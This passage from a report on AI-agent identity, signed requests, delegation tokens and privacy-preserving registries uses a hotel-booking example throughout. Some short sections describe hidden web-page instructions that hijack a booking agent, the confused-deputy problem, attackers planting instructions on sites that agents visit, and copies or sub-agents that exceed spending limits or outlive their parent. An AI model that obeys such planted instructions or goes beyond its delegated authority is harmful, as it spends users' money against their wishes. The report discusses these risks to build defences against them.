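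Other proposals include the model in the hash. Otsuka and colleagues describe one in which any change to the model invalidates the agent's identity. This helps with a recall, because nobody could mistake the new model for the old one, but it hinders long investigations if each change also breaks the link to the agent's past. *Governable Individuals* (2026), which concerns robots and other embodied agents that keep learning, describes two opposing problems. A registered name can outlast the system it first referred to, while checking the agent again after every change keeps the evidence up to date but leaves no lasting party to hold to its earlier commitments.

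Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, take nearly the opposite view from the proposals that hash the model. They define an agent by its identity record, memory and code, and treat the model, the server and the chat app as replaceable. In one trial they moved an agent to another machine and switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its memory and the identifiers of its past tasks. They don't claim that it behaved the same afterwards, though consistent behavior may be what matters most to a hotel deciding whether to trust the agent.

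Zhao and Zhao distinguish between moving an agent and copying it. Copying an agent's files to two servers produces two agents with the same identifier, and both could claim to be the original. In their system, the old copy has to give up its authority before the new one starts, and cooperating services then reject the old copy's requests. They concede that this won't stop a rogue copy that has working passwords of its own.

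Copying an agent can also multiply its permissions. Maria allowed her assistant to spend 300 euros. If each of the assistant's two branches inherits that permission in full, they can spend 600 euros between them without either exceeding its limit. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that rewrite their own code. It treats every new version as a new generation with one parent and a new number. When an agent splits, its children divide its remaining budget. Restoring an old version also creates a new generation, even if the code is identical, so the agent doesn't recover money it has already spent.

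This system uses ancestor links more actively than *IDs for AI Systems* does. If Maria withdraws a permission from an agent, every descendant that depends on that permission loses it too. For a descendant that was offline at the time, the withdrawal takes effect when it next tries to act. Zhu and Wang tested two versions of the system on 32 decisions about whether to allow an action, and every decision was correct. Their guarantees assume that every action passes through the system's checks and that the system has a complete record of descent, so they would not cover a conversation that Maria pasted elsewhere by hand.

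They leave out agents with more than one parent. Agents from different branches may work together but can't combine their permissions. To do something that neither branch could do alone, Maria's merged assistant would need new permission from her.

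## How a service can check that an identifier is real

An identifier such as `booker-5:k7` is only a string of characters, and anyone can put it in a request. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before a counterparty can rely on an ID:

1. The ID that arrives is the same as the one its author created.
2. The party named as the author really did create it.
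3. The ID belongs to the agent that presented it.
4. The counterparty trusts the author.

In the hotel example, the author is the booking company that runs Maria's reservation agent. An attacker who can interfere with the connection might tamper with the ID on its way to the hotel, for instance by deleting the record of a past incident. An attacker might also invent an ID and attribute it to the booking company, which Chan and colleagues call ID spoofing. In instance spoofing, the attacker copies a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent.

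Chan and colleagues call an ID verifiable if it withstands all three attacks. They set aside the question of when to trust the ID's author, which cryptography can't settle. If the hotel has never heard of the booking company, even a perfectly protected ID from that company may be of little use.

### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth, the scheme in Meunier and Major's draft, has bots sign their web requests. To use it, the booking company generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one on its website. Its software then adds three lines to each request, according to a guide by the technology vendor Noqta. `Signature-Agent` shows where to fetch the public key. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the period for which the signature is valid, and a short code that identifies the key. `Signature` contains the signature.

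The request travels to the hotel over an encrypted connection, the kind shown as "https" in a browser, so nobody along the route can change it without being noticed.

The hotel's server then fetches the public key from the booking company's website. The website's certificate confirms that the server has reached the real owner of that web address. If the signature matches the key, the hotel has ruled out ID spoofing, since an impostor wouldn't have the private key. But an impostor could still register a similar-looking address and produce a valid signature with their own key.

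The server also checks that the signature covers the hotel's address and has not expired. Without the address check, a dishonest website that the agent had visited could forward the signed lines to the hotel and pose as the agent. The expiry check limits how long anyone can reuse lines copied from an earlier request to the hotel.

In Noqta's example, the signature covers only the site's address and the key's location, not the booking form, so the same signature would be valid for a request for one room or forty. Encryption protects the form in transit, but the hotel can't use the signature afterwards to prove how many rooms the agent requested.

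*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), which proposes a register of agents, has stricter rules. The signature must also cover a hash of the request's contents, so changing the number of rooms would invalidate it. Each signature includes a random number that the server accepts only once, and by default the signature expires after about a minute. For an important transaction, the server can choose the number itself, so the agent has to sign again at that moment.

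None of these steps fully prevents instance spoofing. The booking company may use one key for thousands of agents, so a valid signature doesn't show which of them sent the request. The company could include `booker-5:k7` among the signed parts, but the hotel would still depend on the company to give each agent the right identifier. If the agents filled in their own identifiers, a hijacked agent could use another agent's.

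Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements about origin to images and other content. C2PA ties each statement to a particular piece of content, so an attacker can't simply attach it to other content. In a long exchange, each statement could also link to the previous one. They offer this only as an illustration of what existing technology could do.

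A signed request doesn't show that Maria authorised the booking or that an AI model was involved. Proving her authorisation requires a separate credential. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity, much as a bot can log in with a person's password.

### A genuine ID can be wrong

Even if the reservation agent's ID passes every check and links to a system card, the card may be out of date. Chan and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card. A service could have verified a signed link to that card and still received inaccurate information. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits to find such errors. Otsuka and colleagues add that a model's documentation does not cryptographically prove that the company is running the model described.

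An accurate ID doesn't make an agent trustworthy. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so proving what an agent is doesn't guarantee how it will behave.

The hotel must also decide what to do with the information. Web browsers warn the user or refuse to connect if a site's certificate is invalid. Chan and colleagues expect that software could make similar decisions about agents, since people sometimes ignore warnings and may misunderstand test results. But they think it is still unclear what information in an ID would justify turning an agent away.

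### Certificates for agents, and the lesson of TRUSTe

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose certification tools for making, checking and revoking claims about an agent. A certificate might state which tools the agent has, how much it may do without human approval, whether it deletes sensitive information after use, or how capable it is. Strong agents may be better at manipulating weak ones, so some users might want their agents to deal only with agents that are no stronger. The claims could come from the user, the deployer or an outside auditor. If counterparties prefer certified agents, deployers will have a reason to build agents that qualify.

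Some claims about an agent are much easier to check than others. An auditor can inspect the agent's list of tools, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent will never break a safety rule, so certifying this would create a false sense of security. An auditor might be able to check whether an agent has ever dealt with a particular other agent, but only by searching its private history. A claim about future behaviour may also become less reliable the longer the agent runs, and Chan and colleagues leave open when the certifier should revoke the certificate. Sometimes the counterparty can check the agent's work instead of relying on a certificate, for example by testing code the agent has written.

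The certifier may also be careless or dishonest. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, certified the privacy practices of websites. Chan and colleagues cite Connolly and colleagues (2014), who reported that the company often made no checks, and Edelman (2009), who found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

Chan and colleagues describe this as adverse selection. A privacy seal may help a dubious website a lot but does little for a well-known, honest one, so dubious sites are the most likely to apply if the seal is easy to get. The same could happen with agents, because a deployer whose agents keep getting blocked has the most to gain from a certificate. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising the certifiers and making them disclose how they check. Careful certification would have turned away many of the dubious sites, so Edelman's finding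 is not evidence against it. But a hotel that knows nothing about the certifier shouldn't treat the certificate as a good sign.

### Stolen keys, lent IDs and false accusations

If a thief copies the booking company's private key, the hotel can't tell the thief's signatures from the company's. The thief's agents could then send spam or attack other services under a genuine ID. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues warn that investigators who depend too heavily on IDs could accuse an innocent user, who may lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed. They recommend that anyone who can see an ID also be able to see whether it has been compromised. They also say an ID should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation or be treated as conclusive.

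Once the booking company discovers the theft, it can replace the public key on its website. A hotel that has saved the old key will keep accepting the thief's signatures until it checks the website again. Drake reduces this delay with login tokens that last about five minutes. Each token works only with a particular private key, so a thief who copies the token alone can't use it. If the owner disables a stolen key, a token issued just before may still work for a few minutes. A service that can't accept that risk may ask the issuer whether the token is still valid.

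Replacing the key won't help if an attacker has hijacked the agent. The agent will sign the attacker's requests with the new key too, so the company has to stop the agent. The hotel may not be able to tell a stolen key from a hijacked agent.

Owners may also share their IDs willingly. A user whose agent has been banned from a service could borrow somebody else's ID, or ask that person's agent to buy something and hand it over. Chan and colleagues compare the second case to adults buying alcohol for minors, and think it would be hard to prevent. They expect people to be more cautious about lending the ID itself, because the borrower could permanently damage its reputation.

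An ID can also make its owner a target. If records of an agent's activity leak, attackers can find out which agents handle a lot of money and which websites they often visit. The attackers could then plant malicious instructions on those websites.

### Identities tied to a physical chip

Software keys are very easy to create, so one person can generate thousands and present them as thousands of independent agents. This is called a Sybil attack. Signatures don't prevent it, because each fake agent can have a valid key. Otsuka and colleagues argue that anyone with a model's files can run many copies, so nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to hardware.

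Drake's proposal uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most modern PCs, to check that an identifier is real. Each TPM has its own key, which the manufacturer certifies. To enrol, an agent contacts a registrar, a company similar to those that sell web addresses. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate and sends the TPM a challenge that only the holder of the certified key can answer. The TPM then creates a second key for signing, which can't be extracted. Finally, the registrar sends a hash of the TPM's certified public key to a central registry, which rejects the application if that TPM already backs another identity.

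The registry never releases a TPM for reuse, even after its owner retires the identity. Drake wrote in an earlier version of the draft, from April 2026, that each fake identity therefore requires buying a separate physical device.

Agents without a TPM can also enrol, but this claim about scarcity applies only to the top two of the draft's five identity tiers.

| Tier | Where the agent's key is kept | Does each identity need its own device? |
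|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A TPM certified by its manufacturer | Yes |
| Portable | A certified smart card or USB security key | Yes |
| Enclave | A protected area inside a processor | No |
| Virtual | A simulated TPM or protected key from a cloud provider | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

Many agents run in the cloud, where they would normally qualify only for the virtual tier. The cloud provider can create as many virtual keys as it likes, so these identities offer no protection against a dishonest provider. A deployer could plug in physical security keys instead, but would need one for each identity.

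The price of a device may not deter an attacker who has already broken into thousands of computers, because the attacker may be able to enrol those computers' TPMs without buying any. Drake also acknowledges that a dishonest registrar could invent TPMs. The central registry would detect a duplicate TPM but not an invented one, so a hotel that relies on the tier has to trust the registrar, just as websites' visitors had to trust TRUSTe.

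A hardware-bound identity shows that a request came from something with access to a particular device. Drake says it proves nothing about the model, the software, or whether the agent behaves safely. Malware on the computer can use the TPM to sign requests, and so can anyone who steals the device. The draft allows for human operators but doesn't require them, so the identity may not lead to a human. It also doesn't identify an instance in Chan and colleagues' sense, because one identity can cover many running copies. The hotel might still not know which copy had booked the forty rooms.

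The draft also deliberately gives no authority a way to revoke an identity. The owner can disable a lost or stolen device, but only by signing with another device enrolled earlier. Without such a backup, the owner loses control of the identity for good. Neither the registry nor a registrar can delete an identity, which protects owners against arbitrary removal but also prevents victims of a harmful agent from having it removed from the register. Any service may still refuse to deal with that agent.

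Drake's draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, and has no formal standing there. The April version was meant to become a standard, but the October 2026 version is meant only to have experimental status. Drake runs the only registrar the draft lists, a beta service called 1id.com, and both services listed as accepting its identities. 1id.com doesn't yet use the latest enrolment procedure for TPMs, which Drake has tried on only four of them.

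### How agents identify themselves now

Most agents on the market offer websites much less than a hardware-bound identity. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. All were general-purpose products available to the public, and each either attracted wide interest or came from a major developer.

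For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Only seven published a stable User-Agent name and a list of IP addresses that a website could check. Six looked like human visitors because they used names resembling Chrome's and connected through home or local internet connections. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, though the sample included other OpenAI agents, such as the Atlas browser.

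Staufer and colleagues took these counts from public documents and didn't test how the agents behaved, so some agents may identify themselves even though their developers don't mention it. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of them made substantive comments.

Support for signed requests has grown since then. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that bot-detection companies have begun to implement Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare runs a programme that recognises signed agents. Noqta lists Amazon, Akamai and OpenAI among the other backers, and the IETF now has a working group on the scheme. A few large companies could make signatures common quickly. Meta and OpenAI sent most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security observed, so most of that traffic would be verifiable if both companies signed all their requests.

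Other developers may prefer not to sign, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Browser Use, one of the products in the index, advertises that its agent browses "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching pages for a user works just like a human assistant, so it doesn't have to follow the rules websites set for crawlers.

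*FP-Agent* concludes that voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth are ineffective against agents that don't identify themselves. Several research groups are therefore trying to recognise browsing agents by their technical and behavioural traces, known as fingerprints. The hotel can use a valid signature to find out which company to contact, but it learns very little from a missing one, because people's ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either.

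## Credentials that show who authorised an agent

When the reservation agent asks the hotel for a room, the hotel may want to confirm that this is agent `booker-5:k7`, that it is working for Maria, and that Maria allowed it to book at this price. A signed request from the agent can establish only its identity. An agent can also work for Maria without having her permission to buy anything, as her price-watching agent does.

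Identity binding is the process of verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. For example, the travel company could check Maria's passport and record that `travel-1:a3` acts for her. Chan and colleagues stress in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that nobody has to publish the link. The agent may also be linked to someone other than the user, such as a manager who reviews its work or an insurer that has agreed to cover its mistakes. Chan and colleagues expect binding to make outsiders more willing to deal with agents, because someone could compensate them for any harm. Binding could also provide evidence that an agent made a contract for a particular person. It is less clear which actions to link, since linking every mouse click is probably infeasible.

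Binding doesn't show what Maria has allowed an agent to do. When she delegates, she gives the agent limited authority to act for her, and a delegation credential records that authority. The credential is a signed statement that a named principal has authorised an agent to do certain things for a certain time.

### Agents that borrow their user's login

Many agents have no such credential and impersonate their users instead. An agent in Maria's browser can log in to the hotel's loyalty programme as Maria. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) objects that outside services can't tell when this happens. The hotel can't give the agent fewer rights than Maria has, or block it without blocking her. If she disputes a booking, the hotel's log won't show whether she or the agent made it.

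Under delegation, the login token names both the user and the agent, typically in fields called `sub` for the user and `act` for the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard, covers both impersonation and delegation, so a service that wants to tell a user from her agent doesn't need a new standard.

Permissions are harder to trace through longer chains of delegation. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain trace a permission back to the person who gave it. The draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) tries to fix one part of this problem, the lack of a consistent way for companies to use the `act` field across different kinds of token.

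### A token for the user, the agent and the permission

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building delegation credentials from existing login technology, so that a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the necessary permissions. At present, someone who wants an agent to buy a flight might paste a credit card number into the chat and tell the agent to stay within a budget, with only the agent's own reliability to enforce that limit.

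The proposal extends OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that tells a website who has logged in. An identity provider, such as Google, checks the user's login and issues a signed ID token, which the website can verify. South and colleagues would use three tokens:

- **The user's ID token** contains information about the user, exactly as in an ordinary login.
- **The agent-ID token** contains the agent's identifier and possibly its documentation, abilities and limitations.
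- **The delegation token** joins the other two. The user signs it, and it contains references to both, such as their hashes, so nobody can reuse it for a different person or agent. It also lists the permissions, when they expire, and where a service can check whether the user has cancelled them.

To set this up, Maria logs in to her identity provider, registers the agent there and signs the delegation token. The company that supplies the agent could register it in the background, or act as the identity provider itself. People who host their own agents could use the scheme too.

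Listing an agent's limitations can prevent mistakes as well as abuse. South and colleagues describe a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary account. The portal gives the agent a specialist's video, which it can't watch, and the doctor overlooks a standard warning that the agent didn't use all the information. If the agent had logged in with a credential that listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a human to review the video.

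Two agents can also check each other's credentials. Without this check, a fraudster's agent could pose as a hospital's agent and submit false claims to an insurer's agent. If the hospital's and insurer's agents use different identity providers, the providers have to cooperate.

A valid delegation token doesn't always lead to a legal identity. South and colleagues would let users link the token to a stronger form of digital identity or to an email account, which could be a throwaway. A hotel that wants somebody it can sue therefore needs identity binding as well.

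The identity provider can also track which services Maria's agents use. Verifiable credentials would reduce this tracking and reveal less about her. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested ways of renewing tokens, cancelling them and restricting them to one service, and a verifiable-credential system would have to reproduce these. South and colleagues expect a mixture to be most practical, for example an agent-ID token with a verifiable credential inside it.

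### Turning instructions into limits

Maria might tell her assistant to "book something nice in Lisbon, but nothing too expensive", which ordinary software can't enforce. South and colleagues therefore distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks, such as booking a trip, and limiting its resources, such as the websites, files and money it can use. Tasks are closer to what the user has in mind, but resources are much easier to list and control. The researchers recommend enforcing the resource limits and treating the task description as guidance. Then an attacker who hijacks the agent still can't use anything outside those limits.

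The user writes the limits in ordinary language, a language model translates them into formal rules, and the user corrects and approves the result. In one example, a user lets an agent read and edit the files in "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. The model lists the project's folders and blocks one called `financials2023`.

The model may mistranslate an instruction, or an attacker may manipulate the translation. The user may miss the error, especially in a long list of rules. Rules also go out of date. The ones in the example may not cover a `financials2024` folder added later. South and colleagues leave testing the reliability of these translations to future work.

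A mistake in the original permissions affects every agent further down the chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose those permissions, while cryptography only prevents later agents from expanding them. If the model lets Maria's assistant spend 8,000 euros instead of 800, a sub-agent could receive permission to spend any amount up to 8,000.

### A trip for 800 euros

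Suppose Maria allows her assistant to spend 800 euros on a trip to Lisbon within 24 hours, starting at 09:00 on Monday. The assistant gives the reservation agent 300 euros to book a hotel.

Under South and colleagues' proposal, the assistant could describe its limits to the second agent in ordinary language, and the second agent would reply with a formal version for Maria or the assistant to approve. Several 2026 proposals use a chain of signed tokens instead. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each token records the sender, recipient, permitted actions, purpose, expiry time and a hash of the previous token. In *AgentCap* (2026), the delegating agent signs the new token, and software rejects any token that would widen the permissions. The example below combines these ideas with South and colleagues' three tokens and assumes that each agent has its own key.

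| Credential | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's ID token | Her identity provider | Maria's account; when she logged in |
| Assistant's agent-ID token | Maria's identity provider | `travel-1:a3`; the travel company; the assistant's public key |
| Maria's delegation token | Maria | Hashes of the two tokens above; flights and hotels for a Lisbon trip; at most 800 euros; valid until Tuesday 09:00; one further delegation allowed |
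| Reservation agent's agent-ID token | The booking company's identity provider | `booker-5:k7`; the booking company; the agent's public key |
| Hotel delegation token | The assistant | Hash of Maria's delegation token; recipient `booker-5:k7`; one hotel room in Lisbon for two nights; at most 300 euros; valid until Monday 15:00; no further delegation |

The reservation agent finds a room for 140 euros a night and sends the hotel its request with all five credentials. The hotel starts with the agent it is dealing with and works back to Maria:

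1. The signature on the request belongs to `booker-5:k7`, the recipient named in the hotel delegation token.
2. The request is for one room for two nights, costs 280 euros and arrives before 15:00.
3. The assistant signed the hotel delegation token, which contains the correct hash of Maria's delegation token.
4. The assistant gave away no more than it had. It passed on 300 of its 800 euros, for a purchase that Maria allowed, with an earlier expiry time, and Maria permitted one further delegation.
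5. Maria signed her delegation token, and its hashes match her ID token and the assistant's agent-ID token.
6. Neither delegation token has been cancelled.

A request for forty rooms would fail the second check. But the agent could request one room from each of forty hotels, and every hotel would find the credentials valid. The assistant and the reservation agent could also exceed Maria's 800 euros between them by spending 600 on flights and 280 on the hotel. Copies of an agent can exceed a limit in the same way.

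*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, describes the same problem when two payments are checked against one balance at the same moment. It proposes reserving the money before authorising a payment. In Maria's case, a payment service could set aside 300 euros when the assistant delegates the hotel booking, leaving 500 for flights. The tokens alone can't do this, because somebody has to keep a running total.

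### Cancelling a permission halfway

At 11:00 Maria changes her mind and cancels her delegation token. The reservation agent contacts the hotel five minutes later. Nobody has cancelled the hotel delegation token, but it depends on Maria's, so the hotel refuses the booking. *AgentCap* checks every link each time and never relies on an earlier result. If the assistant had cancelled only the hotel delegation token, it could still have bought the flights.

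This works only if the hotel checks for cancellations. *HDP* (2026) proposes credentials that a recipient can verify entirely offline. Offline verification works even when outside services are unavailable, but it can't show that Maria cancelled five minutes ago. Short expiry times reduce this risk. Otsuka and colleagues describe another method, in which the identity provider immediately notifies every service subscribed to its warnings.

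An agent can also act on a permission after its company has cancelled it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) imagine a company that allows its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it agrees to a price above $10,000. The company can't simply reverse a deal with another firm, so it has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues recommend confirming the agent's authority immediately before the purchase and allowing a cooling-off period afterwards.

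Expiry times only partly deal with sub-agents that outlive the agent that started them. If the reservation agent is still running after 15:00, it can't make a valid booking, but it can still send messages and use computing power. Reid and colleagues suggest that shutting down an agent should also shut down its sub-agents, and that every agent should have a time limit in case this fails.

### Longer chains and missing links

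Adding agents to a delegation chain takes little computing power. *AIP* (2026) tested a working system in which each further delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of text. The system rejected all 600 attacks in the test.

Permissions are harder to compare when they are written in words instead of numbers. Software can easily check that 300 is less than 800, but not whether permission to book "accommodation" includes a hotel's spa package. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for such comparisons, so they can't always check automatically that each agent has passed on no more permission than it received.

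*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) also reports a formal result that one unverifiable agent can make it impossible to verify authorisation through the rest of the chain. Suppose that Maria had allowed more delegations, and the booking company used a contractor whose agent had only a shared API key. That agent could hand the job to another agent that had a valid signature. The hotel would know which agent it was dealing with, but couldn't confirm that the job came from Maria.

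*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares ways of recording that one company's agent gave a task to another's. If only the receiving company has to sign the record, a thief with the booking company's key could also falsely claim that a task came from the travel company. Requiring both companies to sign prevents this unless the thief has both keys.

Even when every link is genuine, an agent may persuade a more powerful agent to do something the first isn't allowed to do. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents especially susceptible, because the models tend to treat incoming requests as legitimate.

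Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, addresses this by limiting each agent to the permissions that everyone before it in the chain also has. If A₀ is what Maria may do and A₁ to Aₖ are the permissions of the agents after her, the last agent may do only what falls within

A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ.

Adding an agent can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The booking company might have an account at the hotel with no spending limit, but its agent could still spend only 300 euros on Maria's behalf. This works only if the hotel applies the limits of the whole chain, not just those of the booking company's account.

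Besanson also says the log should record, for every action, the whole chain from the original principal, the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool it used, the permissions that remained, and the rules the system checked. For Maria's booking, the chain would be Maria, `travel-1:a3` and `booker-5:k7`. The log has to keep these records in full, including their branches. Otherwise an investigator might find every action in the log but be unable to tell which trace back to Maria, a problem Besanson calls attribution dilution.

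Besanson tested SARC on 50 simulated runs of 1,000 purchase orders each. Every action in SARC's logs had a chain attached, but the experiment compared ways of enforcing purchasing rules and didn't test whether investigators could follow a long chain. Besanson acknowledges that an attacker might lengthen a chain to make it harder to follow.

The records may also be spread across several companies. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign its own part of the log and that all of them use a shared identity system. A signature commits the company to its account but doesn't prove that the recorded action happened. Many organisations can't yet fully track communication between agents. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 24.4% reported full visibility into it.

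### Shared accounts and several principals

Sometimes investigators know exactly which agent caused the harm but can't find the person or organisation answerable for it. Reid and colleagues call this principal attribution failure and describe three forms:

- **Shared credentials.** The agent uses a service account, a login meant for software, that several principals share or that isn't linked to anyone.
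- **Multi-user agents.** One agent works for several people, and the organisation doesn't record whose task it was doing at the time.
- **A gap in the identity system.** The agent has its own identity, but the organisation's records don't properly connect it to a responsible person.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity and a named owner, and say that mature standards already provide the technology. They sound more optimistic than Otsuka and colleagues, but they are discussing agents within one organisation, which can change its own accounts and logs. Otsuka and colleagues are mainly concerned with chains that span several organisations, where no company can fix the problem alone.

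An agent may also need permission from more than one principal. If Maria's trip is for work, she decides when she can travel and her employer decides how much to spend. Besanson would require both to agree, and would accept one person's permission only where the system's designers had explicitly allowed it. For example, a hospital might let any senior doctor approve an emergency exception. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) also allows intermediate rules, such as approval by two out of three managers.

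These rules also affect cancellation. If the work trip needs both permissions, either Maria or her employer can stop it. But if Maria and a colleague use the same agent for separate trips, Maria's withdrawal shouldn't stop the colleague's booking. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system that keeps a shared agent available as long as at least one independent permission remains valid.

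### When a valid booking isn't what the user wanted

Suppose the reservation agent reads a web page with hidden instructions that lead it to book Maria a non-refundable room above a nightclub for 290 euros. The booking still passes all six of the hotel's checks. Otsuka and colleagues leave open whether cryptography could ever prove what an agent is trying to do.

The hotel can still use the credentials to show that Maria authorised her assistant to arrange the trip and that the assistant passed on permission to book a room for up to 300 euros. So Maria can't reasonably claim that the agent had nothing to do with her. But the credentials don't show whether she, the travel company or the booking company should bear the loss.

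South and colleagues relate this to the law of agency, which governs when one person is bound by what another does on their behalf. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an act that an outsider reasonably believed the agent was authorised to perform, even if the principal never authorised it. It is uncertain how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents. A delegation token would let the hotel check the agent's authority instead of judging by appearances. This should protect Maria if the agent exceeds her limits, but it could strengthen the hotel's case against her if the agent stays within them.

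Maria could include more of her wishes in the token. *SentinelAgent* has a field for the task's purpose, where she might write that she wants a quiet room with free cancellation. The hotel can easily check the cancellation terms, but it may not agree with her about what counts as quiet.

Maria could also approve the exact booking before the agent pays. Blackburn and colleagues would link the approval to a hash of the transaction, so that changing the payee or the price would invalidate it. They would ask for approval only for payments beyond the agent's existing permissions, such as those to a new payee or for a larger sum. Asking about every purchase would give Maria more chances to notice the nightclub, but South and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking.

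## Tracing an agent to its owner without publishing the owner's name

A delegation credential lets the hotel check that Maria authorised a booking, but it can also identify her to every business her agents deal with. If agents book her travel, order her medicines and answer her letters, a record of their activity shows much of what she does. Chan and colleagues make this point in *Visibility into AI Agents*, and add that agents may be easier to watch than people because agents' activity passes through deployers.

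Someone harmed by an agent still needs a way to reach the person responsible. One compromise, which Chan and colleagues suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, is for a trusted intermediary to record who owns the agent and release the owner's identity only to authorised parties, for instance for legal action. Others might learn only that a real person is responsible.

### Privacy objections

An identifier such as `travel-1:a3` contains nothing about Maria. But if her assistant shows the same one to every website, the websites can pool their records, much as advertisers use cookies to track people across the web. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues warn that an agent that runs for a long time could reveal a lot about its user's preferences this way. The times and details in an incident report might even identify the user. Chan and colleagues also expect pressure to collect more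 data, because services will want to record any activity pattern that seems to predict abuse.

The deployer may also keep a list that matches identifiers with user accounts. A thief could steal it, or a government could force the deployer to hand it over. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues respond that each party should get only the information it needs. Totals are enough for statistics, and researchers can often use records without names. Investigators would get names only for a specific case, after showing a compelling need or getting an outside adjudicator's approval. These rules limit what a curious official can see, but they don't protect the list from a thief or from a government that ignores them.

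Recognisable agents are also easier for thieves to target, and Chan and colleagues warn that advertisers and political campaigns could take an interest in them too. A business might try to get a particular agent to recommend its products, and a campaign might try to influence a voter through the agent the voter relies on.

Some users could be excluded. If IDs include personal information that correlates with fraud, services may use it to rank people and unfairly refuse some of them. People who decline an ID may also be at a disadvantage, because agents with IDs might come to deal mainly with each other. They might then have to accept an ID despite its drawbacks.

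Whistleblowers have particular reason to worry, even if their names are kept in a sealed record. If a nurse has an agent send a newspaper evidence that a hospital is overcharging patients, the hospital's lawyers may persuade a court to open the record. That possibility alone may keep the nurse quiet. One answer, which Hadfield and colleagues favor, is to require identifiers only for certain activities, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash. A newspaper could then accept tips from unidentified agents, although the deployer's logs might still reveal the nurse.

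### Pairwise identifiers and a third-party registry

The design that Hadfield and colleagues published in August 2026 uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers (PPIDs), which tie an agent to a responsible person without naming that person. They don't explain how to generate these identifiers, but "pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different one. For Maria, the system might work like this:

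1. Her assistant registers with a third-party registry, which records Maria as its principal.
2. The registry issues the identifiers. A pharmacy sees `p-41`, while a bookshop sees `p-97`.
3. The assistant files an agent profile with the registry. The profile lists the agent's provider, its models and their test results, its principal, what it may do and who approved that. It may also describe what the agent is trying to achieve.
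4. Each business decides how much to check. The bookshop might ignore the identifier or only confirm that it exists. A bank asked to transfer a large sum might query the profile for proof of authorisation or the principal's name.
5. If the agent causes harm, the victim takes the identifier to the registry. A neutral third party, called a data escrow, can hold the sensitive records and disclose all or part of them only through due process of law.

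Suppose the pharmacy and the bookshop compare records. The pharmacy knows that `p-41` ordered antidepressants, and the bookshop knows that `p-97` ordered a book about divorce. Because the identifiers differ, the shops can't use them to tell that the same agent placed both orders. If the agent had used the same identifier at both shops, a simple search would have connected the orders.

But the shops can still make the connection if both parcels go to Maria's home. Pairwise identifiers help only if no other detail in the records matches, such as a name or card number, so they protect Maria better when her agents read, search and compare prices than when they buy things.

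The same separation makes it harder to investigate an incident that involves many services. Suppose the reservation agent books one room at each of forty hotels and cancels them all the night before. A shared identifier would show that one agent was responsible. With pairwise identifiers, each hotel sees a different identifier and has lost only one booking, which may not seem worth reporting. The registry could connect the complaints, but only if the hotels send them and it has the staff and authority to investigate. A hotel that blocks the agent also can't tell other hotels which identifier to block.

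The registry becomes a privacy risk because it records which identifiers belong to Maria. If businesses query it before each transaction, it can track her agents across all of them. Keeping her name in a separate escrow would reduce this risk. Hadfield and colleagues say that the scheme needs no new law or government body and could start with existing and proposed industry standards. That would make it easier to introduce, but it leaves open who would run the registry and who would supervise it. Owners could also choose not to register their agents unless businesses or, as some people propose, the law required it.

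### Splitting the record between two agencies

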